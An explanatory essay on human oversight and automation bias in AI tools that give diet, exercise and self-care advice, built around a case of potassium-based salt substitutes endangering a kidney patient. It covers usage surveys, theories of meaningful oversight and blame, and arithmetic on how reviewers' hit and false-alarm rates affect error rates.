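# Human oversight and automation bias in AI tools that advise on diet, exercise and self-care

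## The tools, the people who check them, and the terms

An AI advisory tool recommends what a person should eat, how they should exercise or what they should change in looking after a health condition. Some tools advise the person directly, and others advise a dietitian, nurse or coach who passes the advice on. The usual safeguard against bad advice is human oversight, in which somebody reads the output or watches the system and steps in when it goes wrong. A known weakness of this safeguard is automation bias, the tendency to give machine advice more weight than the evidence for it warrants, so that the machine's errors become the user's. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition* (Mauldin, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, supports using AI to assist clinical care under careful oversight but warns that overreliance on it may make clinicians less attentive.

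### Four kinds of tool

General chatbots are the most familiar kind of tool. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, which answers questions about diet in the same window as questions about any other subject. In *Can you trust AI for nutrition advice*, Ludlam-Raine (2025), a dietitian and spokesperson for the British Dietetic Association, reviewed the answers that ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries gave to five popular nutrition questions. The basics were mostly right, but the answers overlooked risks, and ChatGPT's list of weight-loss diets mentioned few drawbacks and gave too little guidance on when to see a professional. She adds that such tools cannot take a person's medical conditions into account, but her review could hardly show this, since a question like "Which diet is best for weight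 loss?" contains no personal details. A chatbot can adjust its answer to a condition if the user mentions it, but the user has to realise that the condition matters. Unless the user brings the exchange to an appointment, no professional sees it, and only the user can catch an error.

Coaches built into wearables and phones have measurements to work from. WHOOP, which sells a wristband sensor, has a chat-based coach in its app that uses the wearer's sleep, heart and exercise data. Other apps estimate meals from photographs. Mauldin and colleagues cite a review of AI dietary assessment in which food detection was right in 74% to 99.85% of cases and nutrient estimates were off by 10 to 15%. They also note that photographs often miss sauces, oils and seasonings. Here too, normally only the user sees a recommendation before acting on it, although the company can later search its records for patterns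 of bad advice.

A structured programme takes its members through a course with lessons, targets and regular contact. One example is Lark's diabetes prevention programme, in which an automated coach conducts the daily text exchanges. The operator can ask about diagnoses and medicines at enrolment. Staff can also look through a member's record, but they usually do so after the member has received the advice. That may be soon enough to correct a poor exercise target but too late if the advice recommended a dangerous food.

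Drafting tools write text for a professional to review. The health-record company Epic offers software that drafts replies to patients' messages, and the clinician edits, sends or discards each draft. Similar software can draft a meal plan for a dietitian. Only this one of the four arrangements lets a professional stop an error before the patient reads it.

A dietitian who must approve each meal plan before it goes out is a *human in the loop*. A coach is a *human on the loop* if they monitor several hundred members through a dashboard, handle the cases the software flags and can intervene, but don't approve each message. The coach depends on triage, in which software selects the outputs a human should review, so an error that isn't flagged reaches the member without the coach having read it. Neither term describes someone using a chatbot on their own. In either arrangement, whether the oversight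 is meaningful depends on the reviewer's ability, information, time and power to change the outcome.

### How many people ask

Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and a quarter or less used them for diet and fitness information. The television programme Good Morning America reported the diet and fitness figure as 20% of chatbot users, the same as for medical advice. But Gottfried and colleagues give related figures as shares of all adults, so the 20% probably refers to all American adults, or about 50 million people.

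Questions about managing a condition add to this use, and nobody has measured the overlap. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* describes a June 2026 survey that asked 3,488 adults about eight health-related reasons for using a chatbot, none specific to diet or exercise. Thirty-four percent used one for at least one of these reasons. A quarter of all adults used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments and 20% to understand laboratory results. Use fell from 44% among adults under 30 to 17% among those aged 65 and over, who are the most likely to have several conditions and take several medicines.

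KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024. In its March 2026 poll, 19% of those who had used AI for health said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18% said the same of not having a regular provider. Some of these people have no professional who could catch a mistake, even afterwards. All these figures are American and self-reported.

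### The salt substitute

Suppose a 60-year-old woman with high blood pressure and advanced chronic kidney disease asks a chatbot how to cut down on salt but does not mention her kidneys. The chatbot suggests sensible measures, such as cooking from fresh ingredients, reading labels and seasoning with herbs. It also suggests replacing table salt with a low-sodium substitute.

Lower-sodium salt substitutes replace part of the sodium chloride in ordinary salt with potassium chloride, which tastes similar. For most adults, switching to them is good advice and has official backing. *Use of lower-sodium salt substitutes* (2025), the World Health Organization's guidance for policy-makers and health professionals, suggests that adults who use table salt switch to a substitute containing potassium. The evidence came from 26 randomised trials with 34,961 adults, in which the substitutes lowered systolic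 blood pressure (the upper of the two readings) by 4.76 mmHg on average. The rate of cardiovascular death fell by about 23%, though the confidence interval just reached no effect.

The same suggestion is dangerous for this woman. Healthy kidneys remove potassium the body does not need, but failing kidneys let it build up. Normal blood levels lie between 3.6 and 5.2 millimoles per litre, according to *Potassium based sodium replacers*, a paper from SACN, the British government's scientific advisers on nutrition. Mauldin and colleagues note that a high level can be life-threatening if it is not treated quickly.

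NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, says in its guideline on high blood pressure that salt substitutes containing potassium chloride are not for older people, pregnant women, people with diabetes or kidney disease, or people taking certain blood pressure drugs, including ACE inhibitors and angiotensin II receptor blockers. It advises these groups to eat less salt instead. WHO also excludes children, pregnant women, and anyone with impaired kidneys or another condition that hinders the excretion of potassium. The trials left out people whom extra potassium might harm, so their finding of little or no difference in high blood potassium applies to people the investigators had already screened. WHO calls even that information unreliable, because few trials reported it and their definitions varied.

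Specialists disagree about which patients the exclusions should cover. *Potassium Enriched Salt Substitutes* (2024), a review of clinical guidelines, offers draft wording that recommends the substitutes to all patients with high blood pressure except those who have advanced kidney disease, take potassium supplements or potassium-sparing diuretics, or have another contraindication. The wording does not specifically mention age, diabetes or ACE inhibitors, which are all on NICE's list. A reviewer considering a 70-year-old with diabetes and healthy kidneys could therefore cite a credible source either for approving the advice or for striking it out. There is no such doubt about advanced kidney disease, so the woman's case is a fair test of oversight.

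The person at risk may not be the one who asks. WHO warns against cooking a family meal with these substitutes if anyone in the household who will eat it is prone to high potassium. If the woman's healthy husband asks the question and cooks the meal, the answer is right for him but wrong for her, and the record of his conversation would contain no reason to doubt it. She may also not know that she has kidney disease. WHO made its recommendation conditional partly because many people in some places have undiagnosed kidney disease.

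### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias leads to two types of error. A *commission error* is acting on wrong machine advice. The woman commits one when she buys the substitute and cooks with it. Her dietitian would also have committed one by approving the same text from a drafting tool with the kidney diagnosis on the screen.

An *omission error* is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, and it can happen even when the machine has given no wrong advice. Suppose the woman got the tip from a neighbour and logs her meals by photograph in a coaching app. Potassium chloride looks like any other salt in the photographs, so the app shows no alert. Her coach, who opens only flagged records, does not ask what she seasons her food with, and nobody orders a blood test.

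Real tools can miss many cases, which creates opportunities for omission errors. Mauldin and colleagues describe a study of 106,449 hospital patients in which an AI malnutrition screening system flagged 49% of the patients whose discharge records listed malnutrition. A standard questionnaire administered by nurses identified 24%. A hospital would have good reason to prefer the AI system, but a dietitian who assumed that unflagged patients were not malnourished would still miss about half the cases.

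van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, draws the commission error more narrowly, as following incorrect AI advice despite holding clinical information that contradicts it. His version fits the dietitian and leaves out the woman, who had nothing on her side to set against the answer. The difference matters in reading experiments, because many of them simply count how often people accept wrong suggestions. That share is *overreliance*. Its counterpart, *underreliance*, is rejecting advice when it is right.

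If a tool makes 20 suggestions, 16 right and 4 wrong, a person who accepts them all has an overreliance of 100% and an underreliance of zero, and handles 16 suggestions correctly. A more suspicious person rejects two of the wrong suggestions and four of the right ones. Overreliance drops to 50%, but underreliance rises to 25% and the number handled correctly falls to 14. The second person may still have done better, depending on what the errors were. Four needless refusals of a walking target matter little if one of the two errors caught was the salt substitute.

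Accepting wrong advice is therefore weak evidence of automation bias on its own. *Justified trust* is reliance that matches a tool's track record on similar questions. Someone who knows that a tool was right in 98 of 100 comparable cases, and has no better information, has good reason to follow it, even though it will be wrong about twice in every 100 cases. The woman's trust was close to justified, since chatbot advice about salt is sound for most people who ask, but the patient record gave her dietitian grounds to doubt it. To demonstrate automation bias, an experiment must show that participants had such grounds, or could easily have obtained them, and still followed the tool.

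*Complacency* is a lapse of attention. A reviewer who has read 99 good drafts skims the hundredth and misses the line about potassium. Another reviewer reads the line and remembers that potassium is a worry in kidney disease, but concludes that the software must have allowed for it. This second reviewer paid attention but trusted the software too much. The two failings often occur together, but they need different remedies. A rest break may help the first reviewer but will not help the second, who defers to the software even when alert.

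*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or idea one sees, whatever its source. A dietitian who would have set 1,600 calories a day unaided, but sets 1,900 after seeing a draft with 2,000, has anchored on the draft. A colleague's note might have had the same effect. Researchers can separate anchoring from automation bias by presenting the same suggestion once as a machine's and once as a person's. Any extra influence it has when labelled as a machine's is due to automation bias.

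### Why errors in this field are hard to see

An app that coaches people on diet, activity and self-care may send several small recommendations a day, such as a snack, a bedtime or a longer walk. Almost none of them would justify ten minutes of a dietitian's time. But the wording doesn't show which ones are dangerous, so a harmful tip about salt looks much like a harmless one about herbs.

Users rarely find out whether the advice was right. Nobody can feel a fall of 4.76 mmHg in blood pressure. The WHO guideline's estimate of 180 fewer cardiovascular deaths per 100,000 person-years amounts to about one death avoided for every 550 people who use the substitute for a year, and none of them will know who it was. Harm can also go unnoticed. Potassium may climb for some time before the woman notices anything, and a blood test is the usual way to detect it. Mauldin and colleagues describe AI systems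 that detect signs of high potassium from heart data without a blood test. These could shorten the wait, but a person who relied on one could make a new omission error whenever it missed a case.

Because the advice harms only a few users, the harm doesn't show up in averages. A company that compared users' blood pressure before and after its salt advice would see a real improvement on average. A reviewer who approved the same advice for a hundred patients with healthy kidneys would hear no complaints and come to believe from experience that it was safe.

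Users often decide alone and are fairly sure of their judgment. KFF found that 69% of people who use AI for health at least monthly are confident that they can tell true information from false in its answers, compared with 51% of those who use it occasionally or never, though the poll did not test whether they can. Skill at spotting falsehoods would not have protected the woman, because potassium-based substitutes do help to lower blood pressure. She needed the tool or a person to ask about her kidneys, and she needed to be willing to answer. In the June survey by Pew Research Center, 26% of those who use chatbots for health said that they would be not too comfortable, or not at all comfortable, sharing personal health information with one.

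## What makes oversight meaningful: the theory

A person who checks a tool's advice may miss an error, or may notice it but be unable to stop it. Several scholars have tried to define what checkers need to do this job properly. Others argue that checkers rarely have what they need, and that requiring human oversight can then make matters worse.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be the reduction of risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some action open to them would avert it. They must also know about the risk and the action, be able to carry the action out, and want to. This gives four conditions, and an overseer is effective only if all of them hold:

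- *Causal power.* The overseer can change what the system does, or at least what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work is a "pseudo-option", and so is a comment box that nobody reads.
- *Epistemic access.* The overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- *Self-control.* The overseer can decide on an action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
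- *Fitting intentions.* The overseer wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their proper weight. A dietitian paid by the number of plans she approves has a reason to look less hard.

On this account, anyone who has power, knowledge and self-control with regard to a risk is also morally responsible for dealing with it. Blaming an overseer who lacked one of the three is therefore a mistake.

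Sterz and colleagues deliberately used flexible words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" in their definitions, because different settings call for different amounts of supervision. But the definitions don't specify how much is enough. Their account also comes close to making success true by definition, because a reviewer who overlooks the potassium counts as lacking sufficient knowledge of the risk. It is therefore better for identifying what an overseer lacks than for predicting their hit rate, the share of errors they will catch. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires similar abilities in people who oversee high-risk systems, but barely addresses their intentions.

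### Control over the system as a whole

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, asked how people could stay in control of weapons that select their own targets. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because someone who only presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. They propose two conditions for meaningful human control, *tracking* and *tracing*, and apply them to the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules.

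Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons, so that it would behave differently if they were different. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that learns to tell wolves from huskies. It labels its pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolf photographs have snow in the background, so it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. The chatbot's salt advice has a similar defect, since the woman with kidney disease would have received the same answer if her kidneys had been healthy. A developer can test for this by asking the tool the same question on behalf of a healthy person and a kidney patient.

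Tracing requires at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without anyone acting in bad faith. In their example, programmers know a weapon's limits but believe that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The result is a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. A tool that drafts meal plans could easily create such a gap. Its developers might know that it ignores kidney function and expect the dietitian to allow for this, while the dietitian accepts responsibility for the plan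 but assumes that the software has already taken kidney function into account.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each output. People can also keep control by limiting where a system operates. For example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. A coaching app could admit only members whose blood tests show healthy kidneys. But control in this sense doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack controls it and is to blame for the result.

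### Four overseers who fail

Suppose four people each have a chance to protect the woman from the salt substitute, and all four are competent, rested and eager to help. They have self-control and good intentions, so any failure must come from a lack of power or knowledge.

Suppose a dietitian has 30 seconds to approve each weekly meal plan, and one patient with kidney disease is given a plan that includes a salt substitute with added potassium. She has the power to remove it, but she lacks epistemic access, meaning she can't learn enough in that time to know that she should. The plan contains 21 main meals, so she has less than a second and a half for each, even before opening the patient's record. Sterz and colleagues identify this kind of time pressure as a threat to an overseer's knowledge. Giving her more time is one remedy, but 30 seconds might be enough if the software displayed the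 kidney diagnosis beside every ingredient with added potassium.

A coach who can read members' conversations with an automated adviser, but cannot stop a message or contact a member, lacks causal power even if she spots dangerous advice at once. Sterz and colleagues do not count a mere observer like her as an effective overseer. Having members' telephone numbers would give her that power, because she could then reach a member before they acted on the advice. An overseer who cannot stop a message can therefore still be effective if she can change its effects.

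A doctor learns of the advice from a report that arrives a week after the woman received it. He could have prevented the harm with a phone call on the first day, but he did not know about the advice, so he too lacked epistemic access when he needed it. When the report arrives, he can still tell her to stop and order a blood test, but he can no longer undo a week of extra potassium. Whether a week is too long depends on how fast the harm develops. A week may be soon enough if the advice was an overambitious walking target that has made her knees a little sore.

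The last overseer is the woman herself, using a chatbot that displays a notice advising users to consult a professional. Nobody has more power over what she eats or a stronger motive to protect her health. But the notice doesn't mention potassium or kidneys, so she still lacks epistemic access after reading it. A warning that people with kidney disease should avoid potassium-based substitutes would give her the information she needs, if she knows she has the disease.

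### Why automation leaves people the hard part

A reviewer who has the time, the record and the authority that these four people lack might still do badly. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, drawing mainly on industrial process plants and partly on aircraft. Designers often automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable. They then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, usually watching the machinery and taking over when it fails.

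Experiments on vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over from the automation is also difficult. Skills fade when people don't use them, and an operator has to step in just when the process is behaving strangely and calls for more skill than usual. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for its current state, but someone responding to an alarm has had no such preparation. A coach is similarly unprepared when she opens the flagged record of a member she has never spoken to.

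Bainbridge's most serious irony is that the plant installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" because the plant has already decided that human judgment is inadequate for those decisions.

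Monitoring the software is more feasible for a dietitian who has the right information. She probably cannot recalculate the nutrients in 21 meals faster or better than the software, and trying would be a poor use of her time, but she can compare the plan with a diagnosis that the software never received. The half-hour limit does not apply directly, since reading drafts is more active than watching a dial, but a good record can still make her less vigilant. Bainbridge observes that operators will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time, and a dietitian may read hundreds of sound plans before one with the salt substitute in it.

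Bainbridge also proposes remedies. Automatic systems should fail obviously. If a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if this is technically inefficient. Operators should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to her paper, objects to the field's habit of treating variation in how people work as a fault to control. Few of the field's own solutions would work without such variation. A dietitian who departs from her routine to telephone a patient about an odd-looking order is showing this kind of variation, and a service that measures only her speed will discourage it.

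### Green's case against oversight requirements

If effective oversight is this hard to achieve, a law that simply demands it may do damage. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes that argument about courts, police forces and welfare agencies. It has four premises:

1. Policies allow an agency to use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees its decisions.
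2. People cannot reliably provide the oversight that these policies call for.
3. The promise of oversight reassures the public and lawmakers, who might otherwise have insisted that the agency improve the algorithm or abandon it.
4. The same promise shifts responsibility for errors from the leaders and vendors who chose and built the system to the staff who operate it.

He concludes that such policies help flawed systems into use and protect the people who put them there.

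Green supports the premise about existing policies with a survey of 41 documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by adding a person who approves everything. Another 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

Green supports the claim about people's abilities with research into automation bias and studies of algorithms in use. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often went against algorithmic advice, but typically for the worse, by detaining defendants the algorithm had recommended for release. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust it more when it was wrong. He also reports an exception, a child welfare office in Pennsylvania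 whose staff overrode many of the errors in a risk score.

Green's best illustration of false reassurance is a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, software that estimates the risk of reoffending. The court worried about errors, bias and due process, but allowed judges to consult the score when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it can never change a sentence, and that if it can, all the court's original worries apply.

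The argument is weakest on people's abilities when applied to diet and self-care, because none of the evidence comes from those fields. Many of the studies also judge people by their accuracy over all cases, which can undervalue a suspicious reviewer, as in the 20-suggestion example. Green has a partial answer. People give more weight to the factors that an algorithm highlights, so a plan with its sodium content in bold may draw a dietitian's attention to sodium and away from potassium. He argues that if a tool ignores something essential, its owners should change it or stop using it. He is plainly right about the salt substitute, because one rule in the software would protect every patient whose record contains the diagnosis, including those whose plan the dietitian reviews at the end of a tiring day.

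### Who takes the blame

Green's premise about responsibility builds on the work of the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, whose *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examined several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. Many people share control over such a system, some of them far away or long before the accident. Elish argues that when the system fails, others blame the person nearest to the failure, who often had limited control over what the machine did, and confidence in the system survives. She named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, puts it.

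Green describes how Detroit police arrested the wrong man after facial recognition software produced a false match. The software companies and the police chief blamed the officers, though by the chief's own account the system he ran was wrong 96% of the time. Green does not entirely excuse the officers, who had investigated carelessly. But the chief and the companies had made the choices that exposed the public to so many false matches.

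If the salt substitute put a patient in hospital, the dietitian with 30 seconds per plan would be similarly exposed to blame. Her timestamped approval is on file, while the manager's decision to set the quota and the developer's decision to leave out kidney function are much harder to find. By Sterz and colleagues' test, she was not responsible for missing the potassium, because she lacked the knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a pilot has a duty to check before a flight that the cockpit will allow him to do what he ought to do, and that the designers must make such a check possible. By this reasoning, a dietitian who knew that the quota was unsafe and accepted it in silence carries some of the blame, though much less than the person who set it. When the user sees only a disclaimer, the nearest human is the patient herself, so she is the one exposed to blame.

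Elish studied accidents that were already famous, so those cases cannot show how often blame falls this way. *Don't blame me* (2026) offers some experimental evidence of how overseers without real power see themselves. In its simulated drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment recorded perceptions, so it does not establish that they would have worked less carefully. It does suggest that a service cannot create a sense of responsibility just by putting someone's name on a form.

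### Better checks, or checks elsewhere

One reply to Green is that the oversight he criticises was badly designed. Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing human oversight before working out what makes it effective, and they cite studies in which operators caught a machine's errors. Their conditions for effective oversight suggest that trainers could expose reviewers to deliberate errors, and that software could withhold its suggestion until the reviewer has formed an opinion. A tool can also produce a set of answers that has a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set contains one answer, the tool proceeds without a person, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. This approach has improved accuracy on some tasks. Some measures may backfire, however. For example, reviewers who must write a report every time they override the software may stop overriding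 it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that reviewers may be more likely to have the right intentions if they can master their work and identify with it, though this will not remove a conflict of interest.

Green accepts that better design would probably help, and he too recommends asking for a person's own judgment first, but he doubts that better design would help enough. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, and evaluating a prediction can be harder than making one. He also fears that good oversight would make unjust systems harder to oppose. This worry applies to facial recognition, since many of its critics object to its purpose, but it hardly applies to advice on salt.

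His own proposal is institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm for an important decision, an agency would have to explain in writing why the decision suits an algorithm and why this one is trustworthy. It would also need experimental evidence that people can oversee the algorithm, first from tests with laypeople and then from tests with the practitioners who would use it. The public or an elected body would review the case and could refuse permission. If the algorithm were introduced, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used it.

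A private coaching app has no city council above it, so a regulator, or a hospital or insurer that pays for the service, would have to fill that role. Such a body is well placed to catch errors that recur. It can check once, for all users, whether a tool asks about kidney disease before it recommends potassium, as long as it tests the tool on kidney patients separately. But it cannot know what is unusual about one patient. *Automation Complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that plans hospital discharges. The software may send a patient who cannot walk on level ground home for physiotherapy when the record does not mention that the patient lives up several flights of stairs.

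### How much checking a piece of advice needs

Cases like that one are the best argument for the view that a licensed professional must answer for any advice given to an individual, because a professional can ask patients about facts of their lives that no record contains. Janhonen and colleagues add that although vendors sell software as support for a clinician's decision, a clinician under pressure of work may simply adopt its recommendation. If no one could assess the reasons for that recommendation in the time available, the software has in effect made the decision, and nobody can say who is responsible for it. Janhonen and colleagues want a person involved at every stage of clinical care. The view is persuasive as long as the professional has the knowledge and power to judge the advice and change it. Without them, a licensed professional who signs off on the advice becomes the crumple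 zone that Elish describes. Requiring a professional is also a problem for people who turn to chatbots because they have no professional to ask.

At the other extreme is the view that low-risk advice needs no more supervision than a book. The comparison holds for advice that could do little harm to anyone, such as seasoning food with herbs, but not for the salt substitute, which is low-risk only on average. Few people think a dietitian should approve a diet book's advice for each reader. Green's framework also lends the view some support. Where a decision needs little individual discretion and an algorithm is trustworthy, he would let the algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone, because too much human involvement could lower the quality of decisions. But a book contains the same words for everyone, so a critic can read all of it before it does any harm, and its readers know that the author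 has never met them. A chatbot composes a new answer for each user, so no critic can check every answer in advance, and the user may take it as fitted to her own case.

A nominal check can be worse than none if people take more risks because they trust it. Suppose a meal-plan service turns away kidney patients but still sends ten dangerous plans a year to people whose disease it missed. It hires a reviewer who has too little time and catches only one dangerous plan in five. If nothing else changes, eight get through instead of ten. But if the service then feels safe enough to accept kidney patients and the number of dangerous plans rises to 50, 40 get through, four times as many as before the reviewer arrived. Patients can also trust the check too much, since they have less reason to question a plan if the service tells them that a dietitian has approved it.

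## How many errors a reviewer can catch: the arithmetic

The reviewer in the meal-plan example only removed errors. Real reviewers also object to good advice and sometimes replace it with something worse, so a service has to count both effects to know whether its check helps.

### The error rate after review

The tool's error rate, *e*, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The reviewer's hit rate, *h*, is the share of wrong outputs they flag, and their false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs they flag. Reviewers don't always correct the errors they catch, so *r* is the share of caught errors that they correct. For example, a dietitian might remove a salt substitute from the plan of a patient with kidney disease because it contains potassium chloride, but then recommend a low-sodium stock cube that contains it too. The last variable, *s*, is the share of wrongly flagged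 outputs that the reviewer makes worse. A dietitian would do this by removing the salt substitute from the plan of a patient with healthy kidneys if it would have lowered their blood pressure.

The reviewer leaves a share e(1 − hr) of all outputs wrong and spoils a further (1 − e)fs that were right. The error rate after review is therefore:

e(1 − hr) + (1 − e)fs

Review lowers the error rate only if the share reviewers correct, ehr, exceeds the share they spoil, (1 − e)fs. This happens when e, the tool's error rate, is above fs/(hr + fs).

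In an invented example, a reviewer flags 60% of wrong plans (h = 0.6) and corrects 90% of those she flags (r = 0.9). She also flags 5% of good plans (f = 0.05) and spoils 20% of those (s = 0.2). If 2% of a tool's plans are wrong, 10,000 plans contain 200 errors. She flags 120 of them and corrects 108, which leaves 92. She also flags 490 of the 9,800 good plans and spoils 98. That makes 190 wrong plans, or 1.9%, hardly better than the 2% without review. If the developer improves the tool until only 1% of its plans are wrong, the same reviewer corrects 54 of the 100 errors and spoils 99 good plans, so review raises the error rate from 1% to 1.45%. With these numbers the break-even point is about 1.8%. Below it, review adds more errors than it removes, because almost all the plans she reads are good and she wrongly flags 5% of them.

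How often review makes things worse depends on rates that few services have measured. *EduPanel* (2026) reports such rates from another field, in a test of an AI panel that rates teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. At those rates, if r and s keep their invented values, review breaks even when the tool's error rate is 4.8%. The value of r may be too high, because the experts often recognised a bad output without acting on it. They revised their own ratings 21% of the time when the AI was wrong and 17% of the time when it was right. If r were 0.5, review would help only if the tool's error rate were above 8.3%.

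### When some errors matter more

A plain count of caught errors gives a dull menu the same weight as a dangerous one. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm both less likely and less severe, so the count should weight each error by the harm it could cause.

With the tool that is wrong 1% of the time, review raised the number of wrong plans from 100 to 145. But suppose each of the tool's errors does 10 units of harm and each error the reviewer introduces does 1. Without review, the total harm is 1,000 units. With review, the tool's remaining errors do 460 units of harm and the reviewer's errors do 99, for a total of 559, so review looks well worth having. It breaks even when a corrected error is, on average, about 1.8 times as harmful as an introduced one.

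When errors are weighted by severity, review can also increase total harm while reducing the number of errors. With the tool that is wrong 2% of the time, review cut the number of wrong plans from 200 to 190. Suppose that 10 of the original 200 were dangerous, and that a dangerous error does as much harm as 100 minor ones. The reviewer corrects 107 minor errors but only one dangerous error. Of the 98 plans she spoils, 96 become slightly worse and two become dangerous, perhaps because she deleted a warning about potassium. The total harm rises from 1,190 units to 1,279.

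A reviewer could plausibly do well on minor errors and badly on dangerous ones. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looking for two kinds of target at once missed the rarer kind more often. A dietitian who mostly corrects portion sizes may get good at that but still miss rarer, more dangerous errors.

### Noticing an error and objecting to it

A reviewer may miss an error because she cannot tell it from sound advice, or because she has a doubt but doesn't raise it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, separate these two causes using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence. *Sensitivity* is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. *Response bias* is how readily she reports an error, given the evidence she has. Features of the task, the system and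 the person can affect either. Displaying a patient's kidney diagnosis beside the diet plan should raise a dietitian's sensitivity, while requiring her to write a report for each objection would mainly make her less willing to object.

The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who cannot distinguish good advice from bad has a d′ of zero. The reviewer in the worked example, with a hit rate (h) of 0.6 and a false alarm rate (f) of 0.05, has a d′ of about 1.9. If she became stricter about what counts as an error but her d′ stayed the same, her hit rate might drop to 0.4 and her false alarm rate to 0.016.

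With the tool that is wrong 1% of the time, this stricter reviewer leaves 64 errors in place and spoils about 32 good plans. The total is 96, compared with 100 without review and 145 under her earlier threshold. But if the tool's errors are ten times as harmful as hers, her strictness raises the harm from 559 units to 672, so the threshold that gives the fewest errors is not the one that does the least harm. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious moves the threshold, so they catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. They can catch more errors without raising more false alarms only if their sensitivity improves.

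According to Gaube and colleagues, a reviewer has the knowledge she needs only if the information is available, she notices it, and she interprets it correctly. Better training might stop her from dismissing a kidney diagnosis as too mild to matter, but it cannot give her a diagnosis that is missing from the record.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied Langer and colleagues' approach to ten datasets covering more than 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted a person's first judgment, people switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and they kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Those two rates correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4. People were wary of advice in general but poor at telling good advice from bad. A dietitian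 reading a finished draft often hasn't formed her own answer first, as these people had, so she may be much more willing to accept what she reads.

Berger and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if a person and the AI had judged each case separately, with a second person settling disagreements. Accuracy would have been about 4.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary advice, because the AI was usually right. In cases where the AI was wrong, however, accuracy would have been about 12 points lower, because the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of those disputes. A service whose tool is seldom wrong but dangerous when it is might sensibly choose ordinary advice, despite its lower average accuracy.

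### Why reviewers miss rare errors

The worked example kept the hit rate at 0.6 when the tool improved. In practice it would probably fall, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets that appeared in either 50% or 1% of the displays. They missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones. Earlier vigilance experiments had suggested the same pattern, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that they used signals that soon vanished. Mammograms and draft meal plans stay on the screen until the reviewer moves on. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

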